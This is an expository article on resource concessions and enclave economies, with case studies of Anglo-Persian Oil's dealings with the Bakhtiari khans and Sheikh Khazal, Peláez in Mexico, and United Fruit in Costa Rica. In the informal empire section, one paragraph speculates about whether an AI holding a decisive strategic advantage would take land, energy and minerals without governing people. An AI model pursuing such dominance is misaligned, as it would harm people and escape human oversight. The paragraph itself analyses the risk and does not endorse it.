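# Resource enclaves and concession economies: extraction without broad governance

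## What a resource concession is, and how an enclave differs from a colony

A resource concession is a contract in which a government grants a firm the right to extract resources from a defined area for a set period, in return for payments. In the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, much of the world's oil, copper, rubber and bananas came from poorer countries under such contracts, and a good deal of oil and ore still does. The firm usually came from a richer and better-armed country than the one that granted the concession. The British government backed Anglo-Persian Oil, which produced Iran's oil, and the United States backed United Fruit, which grew bananas in Central America.

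Such firms often took a country's most valuable resource, but neither they nor the states behind them took over the country. Local rulers went on collecting taxes, hearing lawsuits and putting down revolts among everyone outside the enclave. Why would a strong party take only the oil if it could perhaps take the country as well? One possible answer is that ruling people costs a lot and yields no extra oil. Another is that the firm needed someone else to rule, and was partly paying for that.

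The firm pays the owner of the resource a royalty on each unit extracted, either a fixed sum per ton or barrel or a share of the value. It may also pay a lump sum on signing, a yearly fee for the land, ordinary taxes, or a share of profits. In most countries the state owns what lies underground, whoever farms the surface, so a firm can get title to an oilfield from the host government alone, meaning the government on whose territory the concession lies.

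A concession often produces an enclave, a site of extraction with strong ties to foreign owners and markets and weak ties to the economy around it. But a firm with a concession may buy from local suppliers and train local engineers until its site is no longer much of an enclave. A plantation can also be an enclave without a concession, if the firm bought the land outright.

### What a firm needs at a site, and who provides it

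Governing means making and enforcing rules for a population, taxing it and providing services such as courts, policing and schools. A mine or a plantation needs some of this, though far less than a country does. The firm wants legal title that rivals and later governments will respect, and physical security for its wells, pipes and staff. It needs transport to the coast, which may mean building the railway and the port. It needs labour discipline so that workers turn up and follow orders, and housing, food and medical care so that they don't leave or fall ill. It also needs courts to settle disputes over land, debts and injuries, and somebody has to tax the population to pay for judges and soldiers.

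Who does each of these jobs is a better guide to the type of arrangement than which state the territory belongs to on a map. The table shows the usual pattern for an enclave and for three forms of rule easily confused with it.

| Function | Enclave | Chartered company | Indirect rule through chiefs | Directly ruled colony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal title | Host government | Company, under its charter and treaties with local rulers | Colonial government, sometimes with chiefs' consent | Colonial government |
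| Physical security | Host government, local strongmen, company guards | Company police and troops | Colonial troops, chiefs' police | Colonial troops and police |
| Transport | Mostly the company | Company | Colonial government or private railways | Colonial government or private railways |
| Labour discipline | Company, on its own site | Company and other employers | Chiefs, who supply workers, and employers | Employers, under colonial law |
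| Courts | Host government | Company | Chiefs, for most local cases | Colonial government |
| Taxing the population | Host government | Company | Chiefs, who pass on a share | Colonial government |
| Welfare | Company for its workers, host government for others | Company, missions | Chiefs, missions | Colonial government, missions |

Taxation is probably the clearest difference between an enclave and a colony. A firm that taxes people who do not work for it is governing them, and it will soon need tax collectors, police and magistrates. The British South Africa Company, which received its royal charter in 1889 and went north looking for gold, ended up levying a hut tax and administering what is now Zimbabwe until 1923. In an enclave, the firm pays the government instead. A colony under indirect rule can look like an enclave to villagers, since a local man still collects the tax and hears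 cases. But the chief answers to a colonial government that can remove him, whereas the host government of a concession is sovereign, at least on paper, and may sign with someone else.

These differences are matters of degree, and some places moved from one category to the other. *The Imperialism of Free Trade* (Gallagher and Robinson, 1953) treats the British charters of 1881 to 1889 as a halfway stage in which London licensed private companies to administer and finance new regions before formal rule came. Residents can also start such a shift. In Turkana, a dry county in northwestern Kenya that successive governments had neglected, oil companies found oil in 2012. Two years later, protesters gathered outside a guarded oil camp to demand jobs and a wider share of the benefits, addressing the companies rather than the national government. Building on the anthropologist James Ferguson's account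 of walled-off oil sites, *Enclave oil development and the rearticulation of citizenship in Turkana, Kenya* (Enns and Bersaglio, 2015) argues that some residents had begun to seek from the companies what citizens normally seek from a state. The companies went along uneasily because they needed local consent to operate. The researchers chose the study's 134 participants for their knowledge of the industry, not at random, so the study doesn't show how common this attitude was. It does show a company taking on some neglected government duties that it had not sought.

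### The theory of enclaves

The idea that a mine can sit inside a country without belonging to its economy dates from the years after the Second World War. The economist Singer read a paper to the American Economic Association in December 1949 and published it in English in 1950. Its Portuguese version, *Comércio e Investimentos em Áreas Sub-desenvolvidas*, begins by contrasting levels of productivity within poor countries. Export mines and plantations used a great deal of capital and imported techniques, while the farms and workshops that supplied local people stayed close to subsistence.

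Singer argued that the export sector had joined the host economy only in a geographical sense. Textbooks counted the sector as a gain for the host country because investment has a multiplier: each round of spending becomes somebody's income, and that person spends it again. But if the drilling equipment comes from Britain, the profits go to British shareholders and the engineers send their pay home, then most of the later spending happens in Britain. By this reasoning, much of what economists called foreign investment was domestic investment by industrial countries on other people's land. Singer noted that Iran's trade statistics fitted this argument, since they left out the imports and exports of foreign companies operating in the country.

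Singer also suspected that specialising in raw materials had harmed the host countries. Iran's oil wells and Chile's copper mines might well be more productive than local farming but less productive than the industries these countries could have built instead. This argument is weaker because it rests on a counterfactual, as Singer admitted. Singer also claimed that prices had moved against sellers of food and raw materials since 1870, but this applies to primary exporters in general, whoever owns the mine. In a footnote more relevant to enclaves, Singer remarked that host countries could have used their royalties to transform their own economies, but had mostly missed the chance.

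The economist Albert Hirschman later fitted that remark into a general scheme of linkages, his term for the push that one industry gives to others. Backward linkages run to suppliers, such as a local foundry that makes parts for the mine, and forward linkages run to industries that process the output. Consumption linkages arise when workers spend their wages nearby, and fiscal linkages when the treasury taxes the enclave and spends the money elsewhere. A typical mine buys its machines abroad, ships its ore abroad and employs few people for the capital it uses, so the host country's gain depends heavily on tax. *Encore for the Enclave* (Phelps, Atienza and Arias, 2015) quotes a 1981 passage in which Hirschman warned that a government must be able to invest the tax productively as well as collect it. This is difficult for a weak host government, and that weakness may have been one reason the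 firm got good terms.

Writing about Latin America in the 1960s, the sociologists Fernando Henrique Cardoso and Enzo Faletto classified the region's nineteenth-century export economies by who controlled production. They distinguished enclave economies, built on mines or plantations, from economies whose own nationals controlled production. Archetti, Cammack and Roberts (1987) observe in *Dependency and Development* that the test seems to be whether the owners are foreign or domestic, although the word "enclave" suggests a fenced-off place. Cardoso and Faletto cared about ownership because it affected politics. Local planters who own the export trade have strong reasons to fight over the state, its taxes and its labour laws. Where foreigners own it, local elites depend much more on what they can obtain from those owners.

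If a government nationalises a foreign mine, the mine immediately stops being an enclave by Cardoso and Faletto's test, which is based on ownership. But it remains an enclave by Hirschman's test, which is based on linkages to the local economy, until it starts to buy from nearby businesses.

Economic geographers largely dropped the enclave concept after the 1970s and turned to studying clusters, places where many firms in one industry gain from being close together. Phelps and colleagues argue for reviving it. They define an enclave as a bounded territory that depends on one or a few large firms, specialises heavily in one activity and has weak links to the local economy, which it uses mainly for a few inputs. The definition does not require foreign ownership. They add that an enclave that brought lasting development to its surroundings would no longer be an enclave. This is reasonable, but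 it makes the common claim that enclaves don't benefit the surrounding area partly true by definition. It would be useful to know how often enclaves make this change.

Their own case, mining in the Antofagasta region of northern Chile, is not encouraging. Workers there used to live in company towns, where the company paid for much of what a municipality would otherwise provide. Now they stay in camps for a limited period and then go home to other towns, sometimes by plane. The company spends little on collective services because workers' housing and their children's schools are elsewhere. Some suppliers operate in the city of Antofagasta or in Santiago, the capital. If the mines' economic links bypass those cities too and lead straight abroad, the whole nation is in effect the enclave, which is close to what Singer had in mind. Mining companies in Chile therefore govern less than they did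 in the nitrate towns, and it is unclear whether the surrounding region has gained from the change.

Some economists find this view too gloomy. Morris, Kaplinsky and Kaplan (2012), discussed by Phelps and colleagues, argue that mining companies now contract out much of the work they used to do themselves, which gives local suppliers an opening. Suppliers seem to have taken it in places such as northern Sweden and Finland and parts of Australia, though researchers dispute the Australian case. Chile adopted a strategy to build a mining cluster at the start of this century, but more than a decade later its firms had made little headway in the knowledge-intensive services that mines buy. Apart from the oil industry in Azerbaijan, the possible exceptions to the enclave pattern that Phelps and colleagues list are all in rich countries, so the surrounding economy may matter as much as the mine.

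### Informal empire

Gallagher and Robinson offered the best-known explanation of why the powerful state behind a firm held back from governing. Their answer was informal empire, the domination of a foreign society through trade, finance and threats, without annexing or administering it. Nineteenth-century Britain, they argued, ran an empire of this kind alongside its colonies, and the two differed only in degree. By an estimate they cite, Britain had built up £1,187 million in credit abroad by 1880, and no more than a sixth of it lay inside the formal empire. British governments wanted secure conditions for trade and preferred to get them from a cooperative local government, so they extended control "informally if possible and formally if necessary". Because they saw rule as a burden, they recognised other powers' claims to African territory in agreements of 1884 to 1886 in exchange for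 free trade there, leaving those powers with the cost of governing. Informal control worked only while the local government kept functioning. In Argentina and Brazil, people who lived off the export trade kept politics friendly to Britain themselves. In Egypt, foreign loans and foreign financial control helped to provoke a revolt. The British army invaded in 1882, meaning to restore a stable government and leave, but it crushed the existing political structure so thoroughly that nothing could replace it, and Britain stayed.

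Historians have long argued over informal empire, and *Informal Empire* (Attard 2022) finds that the dispute is mostly about definitions. D. C. M. Platt attacked the evidence for a mid-Victorian imperialism of free trade, while others, such as Martin Lynn on West Africa, asked whether influence without rule should be called empire at all. Andrew Thompson once called Britain's informal empire in Argentina essentially a myth, but later allowed that the idea was still worth debating. The definition matters for the study of concessions. If a host government signed because it wanted the money and could have refused, the concession was a trade, and we learn little from it about how the strong behave when they could simply take what they want. A concession counts as power that stopped short of ruling only if the host government had no real option to refuse. Many cases fall somewhere in between,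 and one has to look at each.

The question now also arises in the study of risks from advanced AI, where a "decisive strategic advantage" means a lead in power large enough to let its holder dominate the world if it chose to. An AI system with such a lead might need land, energy and minerals but have no use for a governed population. The history of concessions is limited evidence on whether such power can be used without ruling, because no concession company ever held a lead of that size, and even Britain at its height had rivals to consider. Much also depends on why the companies held back from governing. If they did so because governing was a burden, an AI might leave people to govern themselves for the same reason. But if they needed a host government to supply title, order and workers, an AI that could supply these itself, or do without them, would lack that reason for restraint.

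## How Anglo-Persian Oil bought protection from local rulers, 1901–1925

Anglo-Persian Oil and its predecessors paid the Shah's government in Tehran for the right to the oil of Iran, which foreigners then called Persia, and paid local rulers for access to it. Tehran could grant legal title, but it had little control over the south-west, where the oil was eventually found. The Bakhtiari khans, chiefs of a largely nomadic tribal confederation in the Zagros Mountains, controlled the drilling grounds in practice. Sheikh Khazal of Mohammerah, an Arab ruler at the head of the Persian Gulf, controlled the route to the sea.

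### Title from Tehran

William Knox D'Arcy, a British investor who had made a fortune in mining, obtained the concession from the Shah on 28 May 1901. The British minister in Tehran supported the deal and key Persian officials took bribes, according to Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Anglo-Persian Oil Company*. The concession gave him exclusive rights for 60 years to find, extract and sell oil and gas throughout Persia, except in five northern provinces where Russia objected. In return, he promised the government £20,000 in cash, £20,000 in shares and 16 percent of annual profits.

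Under the English text of the concession, which Norouzi (2025) reproduces in *The D'Arcy Concession*, D'Arcy could also take uncultivated state land for free and buy private land at no more than the usual local price. The business would pay no taxes or customs duties, but its buildings and equipment would pass to the government when the 60-year term ended. In Article 14, the government promised to do whatever was necessary to protect the works and the staff. Tehran could not keep that promise, which gave D'Arcy much of his reason to pay others for protection.

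Most of the price of the concession was a share of profits, payable only if there were any. Tehran received its first royalty in 1913, as Malek notes in *History of Iran*, but the local rulers wanted their money sooner.

D'Arcy's engineers drilled first near the Ottoman border and found too little oil to sell. By April 1904 the venture was close to collapse, and the British government feared that D'Arcy would sell out to foreigners or lose the concession. The Burma Oil company rescued the venture by joining D'Arcy in a new concessions syndicate, which Encyclopaedia Iranica dates to 1905. The syndicate moved the search to the south-west, into the winter pastures of the Bakhtiari.

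### Safety from the khans

J. R. Preece, the British consul-general at Isfahan, negotiated with the khans in the autumn of 1905. One of them, Haji Ali Kuli Khan, said the chiefs would not lease a yard of their country for money and had to be partners, and he talked of 20 percent of the profits. The British minister in Tehran wanted to give the tribes no share of profits because the state was already getting 16 percent. The khans came down to 5 percent of the shares up to a certain value and a lower rate above it. D'Arcy wanted a ceiling, which the khans took as an attempt to cheat them, and they eventually accepted a flat 3 percent without one. Preece was astonished to get such good terms. His report is among the India Office papers in the Qatar Digital Library's *File 1421/1908 Pt 4 'Persia'*.

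Both sides signed on 15 November 1905. The main text, also in the Qatar Digital Library file, resembles both a lease and a contract with a security firm. The khans gave uncultivated land free and were to receive the usual price for cultivated land. They would post guards on the roads and at the camps for £2,000 a year, payable quarterly in advance. The fee would rise by £1,000 once oil was ready to flow through a pipeline, and the khans would also receive 3 percent of the ordinary shares in any company formed to extract oil in their country.

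In exchange, the khans accepted liability for any robbery or damage in Bakhtiari country, whether by their own tribesmen or outsiders. D'Arcy's side had to build two towers for ten guards beside each permanent camp and keep its cash in iron safes. The khans' head guards were also to control the Persian labourers and, after informing the company's agent, punish any who became lazy. This gave the employer some labour discipline without its own police force.

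Preece signed the agreement for D'Arcy under a power of attorney, according to the last page of the Qatar Digital Library file. If drilling spoiled the tribe's existing oil springs and the parties could not agree on compensation, the British consul at Isfahan, a post Preece himself held, would arbitrate. The final article gave the khans the company's buildings at the end of the concession, although D'Arcy had already promised the same buildings to the Iranian state.

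In 1906 Persia's foreign minister declared the khans' agreement with the British void, arguing that landowners could lease or sell their land but could not sign away the government's rights. He was probably right about the law, but the government had no troops in the Bakhtiari mountains to enforce his decision, and the khans and the British carried on as before.

### Guards, pay and the Indian troops

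The protection was poor from the start. Within weeks George Reynolds, the engineer in charge of drilling, complained that the guards were present but did not keep watch. Some khans told a company surveyor that anyone working there without a guard would get hurt, which could have been advice or a threat.

Pay was one cause of the trouble. The translated agreement gives the fee as £2,000, but British officials soon wrote as if it were £1,500 and advised withholding the other £500 until the guarding improved. The khans answered that they needed the money to guard properly. The syndicate was more inclined to pay, partly because Reynolds wanted to give the khans no excuse for a quarrel.

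The khans were also fighting each other. Cohoon (2017), in *The Imperial Frontier*, a master's thesis based on British diaries from the Gulf, describes a struggle over the post of *ilkhani*, or paramount chief, in which each side feared that the company would pay the guard money to the other. Samsam al-Saltaneh, who held the post in 1905, asked that nobody be paid without a receipt sealed by all the chiefs who had signed. When the Shah removed him in 1907, Samsam ordered the guards to leave the oil field. The contract treated the rival khans as a single party. It also paid them in advance, so the syndicate could punish bad guarding only by withholding the next instalment, which might provoke worse trouble.

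Sheikh Khazal repeatedly tried to calm these disputes, and by Cohoon's account the syndicate could not do without him as a mediator. But by September 1907 the British minister in Tehran had decided that the local guards were useless and that nothing could be expected from the Persian government. The British government arranged for a small detachment of Indian cavalry, which arrived that December.

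An MP asked whether these troops had gone to Iran to protect a private oil concession. Hansard's *HC Deb 03 February 1908 vol 183 c519* (1908) records the minister Walter Runciman's reply that twenty men and two officers had temporarily reinforced the consular escort at Ahwaz, at the joint expense of Britain and India. Runciman added that the Persian government had raised no objection, but the Iranian foreign minister had objected in December, fearing that Russia would use the troops as an excuse to send more of its own. Arnold Wilson, the lieutenant who brought the detachment, later wrote that it was called a consular guard but its real job was to protect the drillers.

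Reynolds struck oil at Masjed Soleyman on 26 May 1908. D'Arcy at first thought that the Indian guards could go home because the khans had been behaving well, but at the end of the year he warned the Foreign Office of violence if they left. They left in 1909, the year the Anglo-Persian Oil Company was formed. With only twenty soldiers, the guard was too small to hold the region against the Bakhtiari. It was there to protect a few camps, and perhaps to remind the khans that attacking the drillers would have consequences beyond the loss of a fee.

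### Buying the ground in 1911

The discovery of oil raised the price of land. The company's agent proposed buying outright the oil fields and the strips of land for the pipeline and road, and once again a British official, the consul J. Ranking, negotiated. The company had badly underestimated the area it needed. London raised its limit to £18,000 shortly before the talks, according to Ranking's despatch in the Qatar Digital Library file, and the final price was £22,000.

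The company had already advanced £5,000 of this the year before. It was to pay £10,000 in June and £5,000 in September, with a further £2,000 for two khans who had taken part. Ranking thought that the khans had behaved with restraint. In a passage held by the Qatar Digital Library, he wrote that they were selling land in which the company had invested £1,500,000 and knew that it had to buy. The fields manager told him that even £50,000 would not have been excessive.

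In a letter in the Qatar Digital Library file, Charles Greenway, the company's managing director, complained mildly that the £22,000 price was far above the land's value for farming. The D'Arcy concession had promised land at ordinary local prices, but that promise was worth little once the sellers could stop the work and the company could not move the wells. The price was still low compared with the cost of starting again elsewhere.

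The khans begged the company to keep the sale secret for at least six months. They feared that newspapers in Tehran would report that they had handed part of their territory to the British.

### Sheikh Khazal and the route to the sea

The oil had to travel well over a hundred miles to the coast. The company wanted a strip of land for the pipeline and a site for a refinery on the island of Abadan, both in territory Khazal controlled. Khazal acknowledged the Shah and paid taxes, but ran the area largely without interference.

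Britain had been courting Sheikh Khazal of Mohammerah since before the discovery of oil. In December 1902 the British minister promised that the navy would defend Mohammerah against a foreign power, and that Britain would support Khazal as long as he remained loyal to the Shah and followed British advice. Khazal used foreign competition to get more from Britain. *British Relations with Khazal, Sheikh of Mohammerah*, a memorandum by the British official Hugh K. Grey in the Qatar Digital Library, describes hints about other powers as one of his bargaining assets. When Khazal asked for a loan of £10,000 in 1909, British officials hesitated and then offered less. He borrowed £1,000 from a German trading firm, and soon afterwards the British government lent him the full £10,000, using money supplied by Anglo-Persian.

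On 16 July 1909 the company signed a lease for the sites on Abadan and elsewhere. A draft from June had set the rent at £6,500 for ten years and let the pipeline cross Sheikh Khazal's land free of charge. The leased land would revert to Khazal when the concession expired. He asked the British to hide the agreement from Tehran, as the khans would do two years later.

Sheikh Khazal's lease of Abadan did not stay secret. Revolutionary forces, including the Bakhtiari, had just taken the capital, and Haji Ali Kuli Khan, now titled Sardar Asad, became minister of the interior. He demanded a copy of the lease and argued that Abadan belonged to the state and the sheikh had no right to lease it. Tehran had used much the same argument against Sardar Asad's own agreement of 1905. Preece warned that Britain would not allow anyone to interfere with Khazal, and the minister promised to leave the sheikh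 alone. The refinery opened in 1912.

### What the British state added

By then British officials had negotiated the company's contracts, signed one of them, arbitrated its disputes and lent money to its landlord, all before the government owned any shares in the company. No ordinary oil company could have hired these services. Khazal would have charged far more for his cooperation, and might have refused it altogether, if the company had been unable to offer him the Royal Navy's protection as well as rent.

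In 1914 the British government also became the company's majority owner, because the navy was changing from coal to oil and wanted a supply under British control. An Act of Parliament gave the government 53 percent of the shares, by Encyclopaedia Iranica's figure, and two directors who could veto the company's decisions. The Admiralty signed a thirty-year contract for fuel at reduced prices. The shares were also a good investment. By December 1932 the government had received £9,977,344 in dividends and interest, according to *Anglo-Persian Oil*, a newspaper report in Papers Past, while Iran's royalties up to the end of 1931 came to £11,265,000.

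During the First World War, the local rulers whom Britain and the company had paid to keep order could not always do so. On 22 November 1914, the day British forces occupied Basra, Khazal received a new written assurance of British support. In 1915 tribesmen cut the pipeline. Encyclopaedia Iranica attributes the attack to Bakhtiari whom German agents had stirred up. Grey's memorandum, held by the Qatar Digital Library, describes a revolt by tribes under Khazal's own authority, whom Turkish agents had roused by preaching holy war. Both accounts may be true. Khazal helped to restore order, but only after British troops had driven back the Turks. Britain later raised the South Persia Rifles, which the Iranian government recognised in 1917 under British pressure.

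The company tried to make Tehran pay for damage to the pipeline. It claimed £614,000, arguing that Iran was responsible, and withheld royalties until Iran settled. The claim was hard to reconcile with the company's history of buying protection from Tehran's rivals. Sydney Armitage-Smith, a British Treasury official who negotiated for the Iranian government, found the company at fault for failing to pay in full. In 1920 the company dropped the claim and offered £1,000,000 to settle what it owed up to March 1919.

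The Anglo-Persian Agreement of 1919 would have made Iran something like a British protectorate, but the Iranian parliament repudiated it in January 1921. The oil kept flowing in the meantime, which suggests that the company, though it had plainly needed the army, did not need a protectorate.

### Why Britain dropped its local allies

A month after that vote, an officer named Reza Khan helped seize power in Tehran and began building an army that could control the provinces. Britain at first tried to accommodate both Reza Khan and the southern chiefs. After tribesmen routed a government detachment in Bakhtiari country in 1922, Reza Khan suspected the Bakhtiari and Khazal, and people in Tehran accused Britain of planning to partition Iran. According to Grey's memorandum in the Qatar Digital Library, Reza Khan then assured the British minister, Percy Loraine, that nothing he did would endanger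 the oil company's interests.

That assurance removed much of the reason for protecting Khazal. Britain had dealt with local rulers because the government in Tehran could not guard the oil, and now it might soon be able to. London also wanted a strong state in Iran as a barrier to Soviet influence, but it still had some hesitation. The Foreign Office believed that Reza Khan depended on British money and could be made to respect British interests, and according to the Qatar Digital Library memorandum it arranged for warships to stand ready in case Khazal needed support. The ships would have served to slow Reza Khan down, not to keep the south-west permanently out of Tehran's control.

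When Khazal moved towards open defiance in 1924, the Foreign Office invoked the conditions attached to its promises. It told its representative that it would honour the guarantees as long as the sheikh kept to those conditions, but that he could not expect help if he started a war and lost it. The Qatar Digital Library memorandum adds that London worried that other British contacts, such as the oil company's local staff, might lead Khazal to expect sympathy. Those who worked beside the sheikh may well have valued the old arrangement more than the diplomats did.

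Khazal gave way, and in 1925 Reza Khan's men arrested him and took him to Tehran, where he died eleven years later. Encyclopaedia Iranica describes Loraine's policy as non-intervention and a recognition of political realities, but adds that most Iranians found this hard to believe. Cohoon quotes the historian Stephanie Cronin's harsher description of the change in policy as "ruthlessly pragmatic".

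The Bakhtiari khans lost their privileges more slowly. Reza Khan had been playing one Bakhtiari faction against another since 1922, and relied on a few khans to control the rest. By 1930 the government had revoked the khans' oil privileges, and their shares went to the state, according to a University of Tehran study, *Britain's oil relations with Bakhtiari Khans (1354-1322 AH / 1905-1935)*. A few khans still did well under the new regime, but the Arab tribes fared worse. Reza Khan's government took over the province the tribes called Arabistan, made Khuzestan its official name, broke up the old power structures and, by Cohoon's account, discriminated against local Arabs.

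The company kept its wells but lost the local rulers whose independence had limited Tehran's power over it. From then on it dealt with a single government that both held the title and controlled the territory. That government forced a renegotiation in 1933 and nationalised the industry in 1951.

### Manuel Peláez, ally or extortionist

Foreign companies in Mexico made similar payments during the revolution to Manuel Peláez, a landowner in northern Veracruz whose family leased land to oil companies. Peláez took up arms in late 1914, and his forces held the main oil fields south of Tampico for most of the time until 1920. The monthly payments came chiefly from the American-owned Huasteca Petroleum and the British-owned El Águila, and by the later years they ran to tens of thousands of dollars. The companies also paid taxes to the government of Venustiano Carranza, which held the ports.

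Carranza's supporters regarded Peláez as a hireling of the oil companies. He rejected the constitution of 1917, which claimed underground oil for the nation, and his troops kept the government out of the fields. The companies told Washington that they paid under duress, since Peláez could wreck their wells and pipelines. The payments alone don't show whether he was an ally or an extortionist, because a company would pay either one. As a landlord, he also stood to lose from Carranza's oil policy whether or not anyone paid him. The payments probably began as extortion and became convenient. They bought a fair amount of order, as Mexican oil output rose every year until 1921. In 1920 Peláez joined the revolt that overthrew Carranza, and the new government soon eased him out of the oil region.

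The Bakhtiari khans were in a similar position when they warned the surveyor about working without a guard. Anyone who sells protection on land he controls is partly being paid not to attack. Khazal had less need to make threats because Britain had promised to support him against his enemies. Peláez never had such a promise, but both men lost power when a strong central government returned.

### Whether the surrounding society was left alone

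Anglo-Persian did not tax the Bakhtiari or run their courts, but its money and contracts affected who governed them. Preece, the consul who had gone into the mountains to arrange drilling, explained the politics of the 1905 agreement in a report dated nine days after the signing, now in the Qatar Digital Library file. Samsam and the deputy chief had insisted on the deal because it would raise their standing, bind them to Britain and "secure them from undue interference by the supreme Government", meaning Tehran. Preece urged the British legation to support the two men as leaders of the tribe, even if that meant exiling their rival, Haji Ali Kuli Khan.

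Under the 1911 sale, the Lurs who lived near the oil lands lost any right to enter, farm or graze animals there. They had resisted the company by ploughing up its drilling sites. The khans declared in advance that any claim to the land by the Kili seyyids, a local group who traced their descent from the Prophet, would be void. They also ordered the people of the Batwand district, on pain of severe punishment, to let company staff camp anywhere and to give them water. The company did not need to issue these orders itself because it had paid the khans, who had the authority to do so. The orders are enclosed with Ranking's despatch in the Qatar Digital Library file.

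It is harder to judge how much of the wider upheaval to blame on oil. Cohoon argues that the syndicate's presence set off a power struggle that ended in the rise of a few Bakhtiari families and the fall of the Arab tribes. The timing fits, but the khans' feud was older than the agreement. The report in which Preece urged support for Samsam, in the Qatar Digital Library file, also describes Tehran widening the breach by bypassing the chiefs and writing to Haji Ali Kuli Khan about tribal business. He already had powerful friends in the capital and had visited Europe in 1901, and a guard fee of £2,000 a year seems too small to explain how he became a minister. But the fee was large enough to fight over, and it gave whoever held the chieftaincy an income that did not depend on the tribesmen.

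Khazal's case is more mixed. Tehran had sent a force to seize his predecessor in 1888, two decades before anyone struck oil, and in the 1920s Reza Khan subdued tribes all over Iran, including many with no oil nearby. Without the British, Khazal might have fallen sooner. But their support also gave him reason to think he could defy Tehran in 1924, without giving him any reason to prepare his people for its withdrawal.

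## How far companies governed their own workers

At its first drilling camps, Anglo-Persian left part of its labour discipline to the Bakhtiari khans, whose head guards could punish workers they thought lazy. Companies that needed more workers usually did more of the governing themselves. United Fruit needed about 150 permanent workers for each banana farm of 324 hectares, and in Costa Rica it gave them houses, doctors and schools. The rubber companies of the Congo Free State wanted the labour of every able-bodied man in their territory, and they sent armed guards to get it. The oil companies off the coast of Angola employ very few Angolans and have little to do with other Angolans.

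Much of this variation depends on how much labour the firm needed and whether workers could leave. A firm that needs many workers has to offer enough to keep them if they are free to leave. If they aren't, force may be cheaper than providing hospitals. A firm that needs hardly anyone has little reason to pay for either. The evidence on bananas and rubber is unusually good because economists have compared households on either side of old concession boundaries. The evidence on oil is mostly ethnographic, so it is better for describing how the sites work than for isolating causes.

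### The edge of United Fruit's land in Costa Rica

In 1884 the Costa Rican government granted the American contractor Minor Keith a large area of undeveloped land in return for finishing a railway from the capital to the Caribbean coast. Keith had planted bananas beside the track to feed the workers and found that they sold well abroad. United Fruit, founded in 1899, grew bananas in the country until 1984, on about 8.5 percent of the national territory.

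Méndez and Van Patten (2022), in *Multinationals, Monopsony, and Local Development*, set out to measure the company's effect on living standards. The company had chosen flat land near the coast, so they could not simply compare banana districts with the rest of the country. Instead, they looked for a stretch of boundary that the company had not chosen. Méndez-Chacón and Van Patten (2020), in *Multinationals, Monopsony and Local Development*, an earlier version of the study, explain its origin. The company and the government disputed the extent of the concession, and a 1904 decree gave some of the disputed land to the state, with the Reventazón River as the limit. Splitting existing plots would have been expensive, so officials assigned each plot that straddled the river entirely to one side. The law also barred the company from buying back the state's land.

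The terrain is similar on both sides of this stretch of the boundary. Within five kilometres of it, the average elevation is 38.6 metres inside the company's land and 38.2 metres outside. Earlier settlement hardly complicates the comparison, since the 1864 census counted only 545 people on the entire Caribbean coast.

The method, called a regression discontinuity, tests for a sudden jump in living standards at the boundary. Soil, climate and distance to market change gradually across the line, so a jump exactly there probably comes from the difference between the company's land and everyone else's. The 2020 version used 8,786 households within five kilometres of the line, from the censuses of 1973, 1984, 2000 and 2011. Because the later censuses did not ask about income, the economists counted a household as poor if it fell short on at least one of four basic needs: housing, sanitation, schooling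 for its children, and enough earning capacity to support its members.

Across the four censuses, households on former company land were 12.4 percentage points less likely to be poor, in a sample where 48 percent of households were poor. In 1973, when the company was still operating, they were 29 percent less likely to be poor than their neighbours across the boundary. By 2011, 27 years after the company stopped growing bananas there, the gap had narrowed by 56 percent.

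In *Supplement to “Multinationals, Monopsony, and Local Development”*, Méndez and Van Patten (2022) also make a wider comparison of 13,850 households along every part of the boundary where the land is similar on both sides, and find an average gap of 10.3 points.

| Census | Households in poverty, whole sample | Gap in favour of company land |
|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 71.3% | 10.2 points |
| 1984 | 57.1% | 9.1 points |
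| 2000 | 42.9% | 12.2 points |
| 2011 | 35.9% | 9.5 points |

In this larger sample, the gap hardly narrowed. The 1973 estimate is imprecise, however, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about twenty points. It is therefore unclear how fast the advantage faded, but it clearly outlasted the company by decades.

The result holds up under some demanding checks. The gap vanished when Méndez and Van Patten moved the boundary two or four kilometres north or south, so that they were comparing households on the same side of the real line. The gap remained when they looked only at places where the boundary does not follow the river, so the river is unlikely to explain it. One weakness is that their poverty measure counts education twice, because it estimates earning capacity partly from years of schooling. But satellite images, which do not depend on the census,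 show night-time lights 21 percent brighter on the former company land. By the usual conversion, that means output is about 6 percent higher.

### Why a fruit company built schools

United Fruit provided many of the services a municipality would, and some of them better. By 1942 it ran three hospitals in Costa Rica, and by 1955 it had built 62 primary schools. It also supplied free housing, safe drinking water, sewers and sports grounds. It deducted 2 percent of wages for medical care, much like a tax levied only on employees. Between 1947 and 1963 the company spent on average 23 percent more per pupil than the government did, according to Méndez-Chacón and Van Patten.

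These services were mainly for employees and their families. From 1907 to 1917, the company's hospitals spent more than twice as much per patient on them as on outsiders. The general manager of the Medical Department said that cleaning up all the company's land was commercially impossible, so the department concentrated on the camps and larger communities where employees lived.

The plantation needed hospitals to keep labourers fit for work in a tropical forest where about five thousand workers had died building the railway. According to the company's reports from the 1920s, it provided schools, churches and amusement halls because workers kept leaving. One superintendent estimated that a labourer stayed in his division for less than two months on average. Coffee growers paid high wages at harvest time, and workers who had saved a little money could also go home. In its 1925 report, the company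 proposed comfortable camps with gardens, schools and entertainment for the families of married men, because it had to "take an interest in our people" if it wanted to keep them. Spending rose in the middle of the decade. In 1929 a farm superintendent wrote that the old labour shortages had stopped recurring.

The Medical Department wrote many of these reports and had its own reasons to argue for a bigger budget. But self-interest would more naturally have led it to ask for clinics than for schools, and the company did pay for the schools.

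The company also wanted control. According to the report for 1922, people in stable communities "can be kept under more strict control" than a shifting population. Workers had to live on the plantation, and company doctors wanted to stop them travelling to the surrounding villages, where malaria was harder to contain. The company was the landlord for families in the camp, ran their schools and carried out health inspections.

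The company provided schooling roughly up to the level that served its own interests. It ran no secondary schools, and children who finished primary school were old enough to work. Among people who had not recently moved, Méndez and Van Patten find that those on former company land were 4.8 percentage points more likely to have completed primary school, but they find no difference in secondary education.

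The gap does not seem to come from abler people moving to the plantations and leaving better-off descendants. In 1973 migrants to the company's side had about four months less schooling than migrants to the other side, and the 1927 census also shows less educated people moving to company regions. Nor does the company seem to have created the gap by impoverishing its neighbours, since households just outside the line were better off in 1973 than those in other rural areas nearby.

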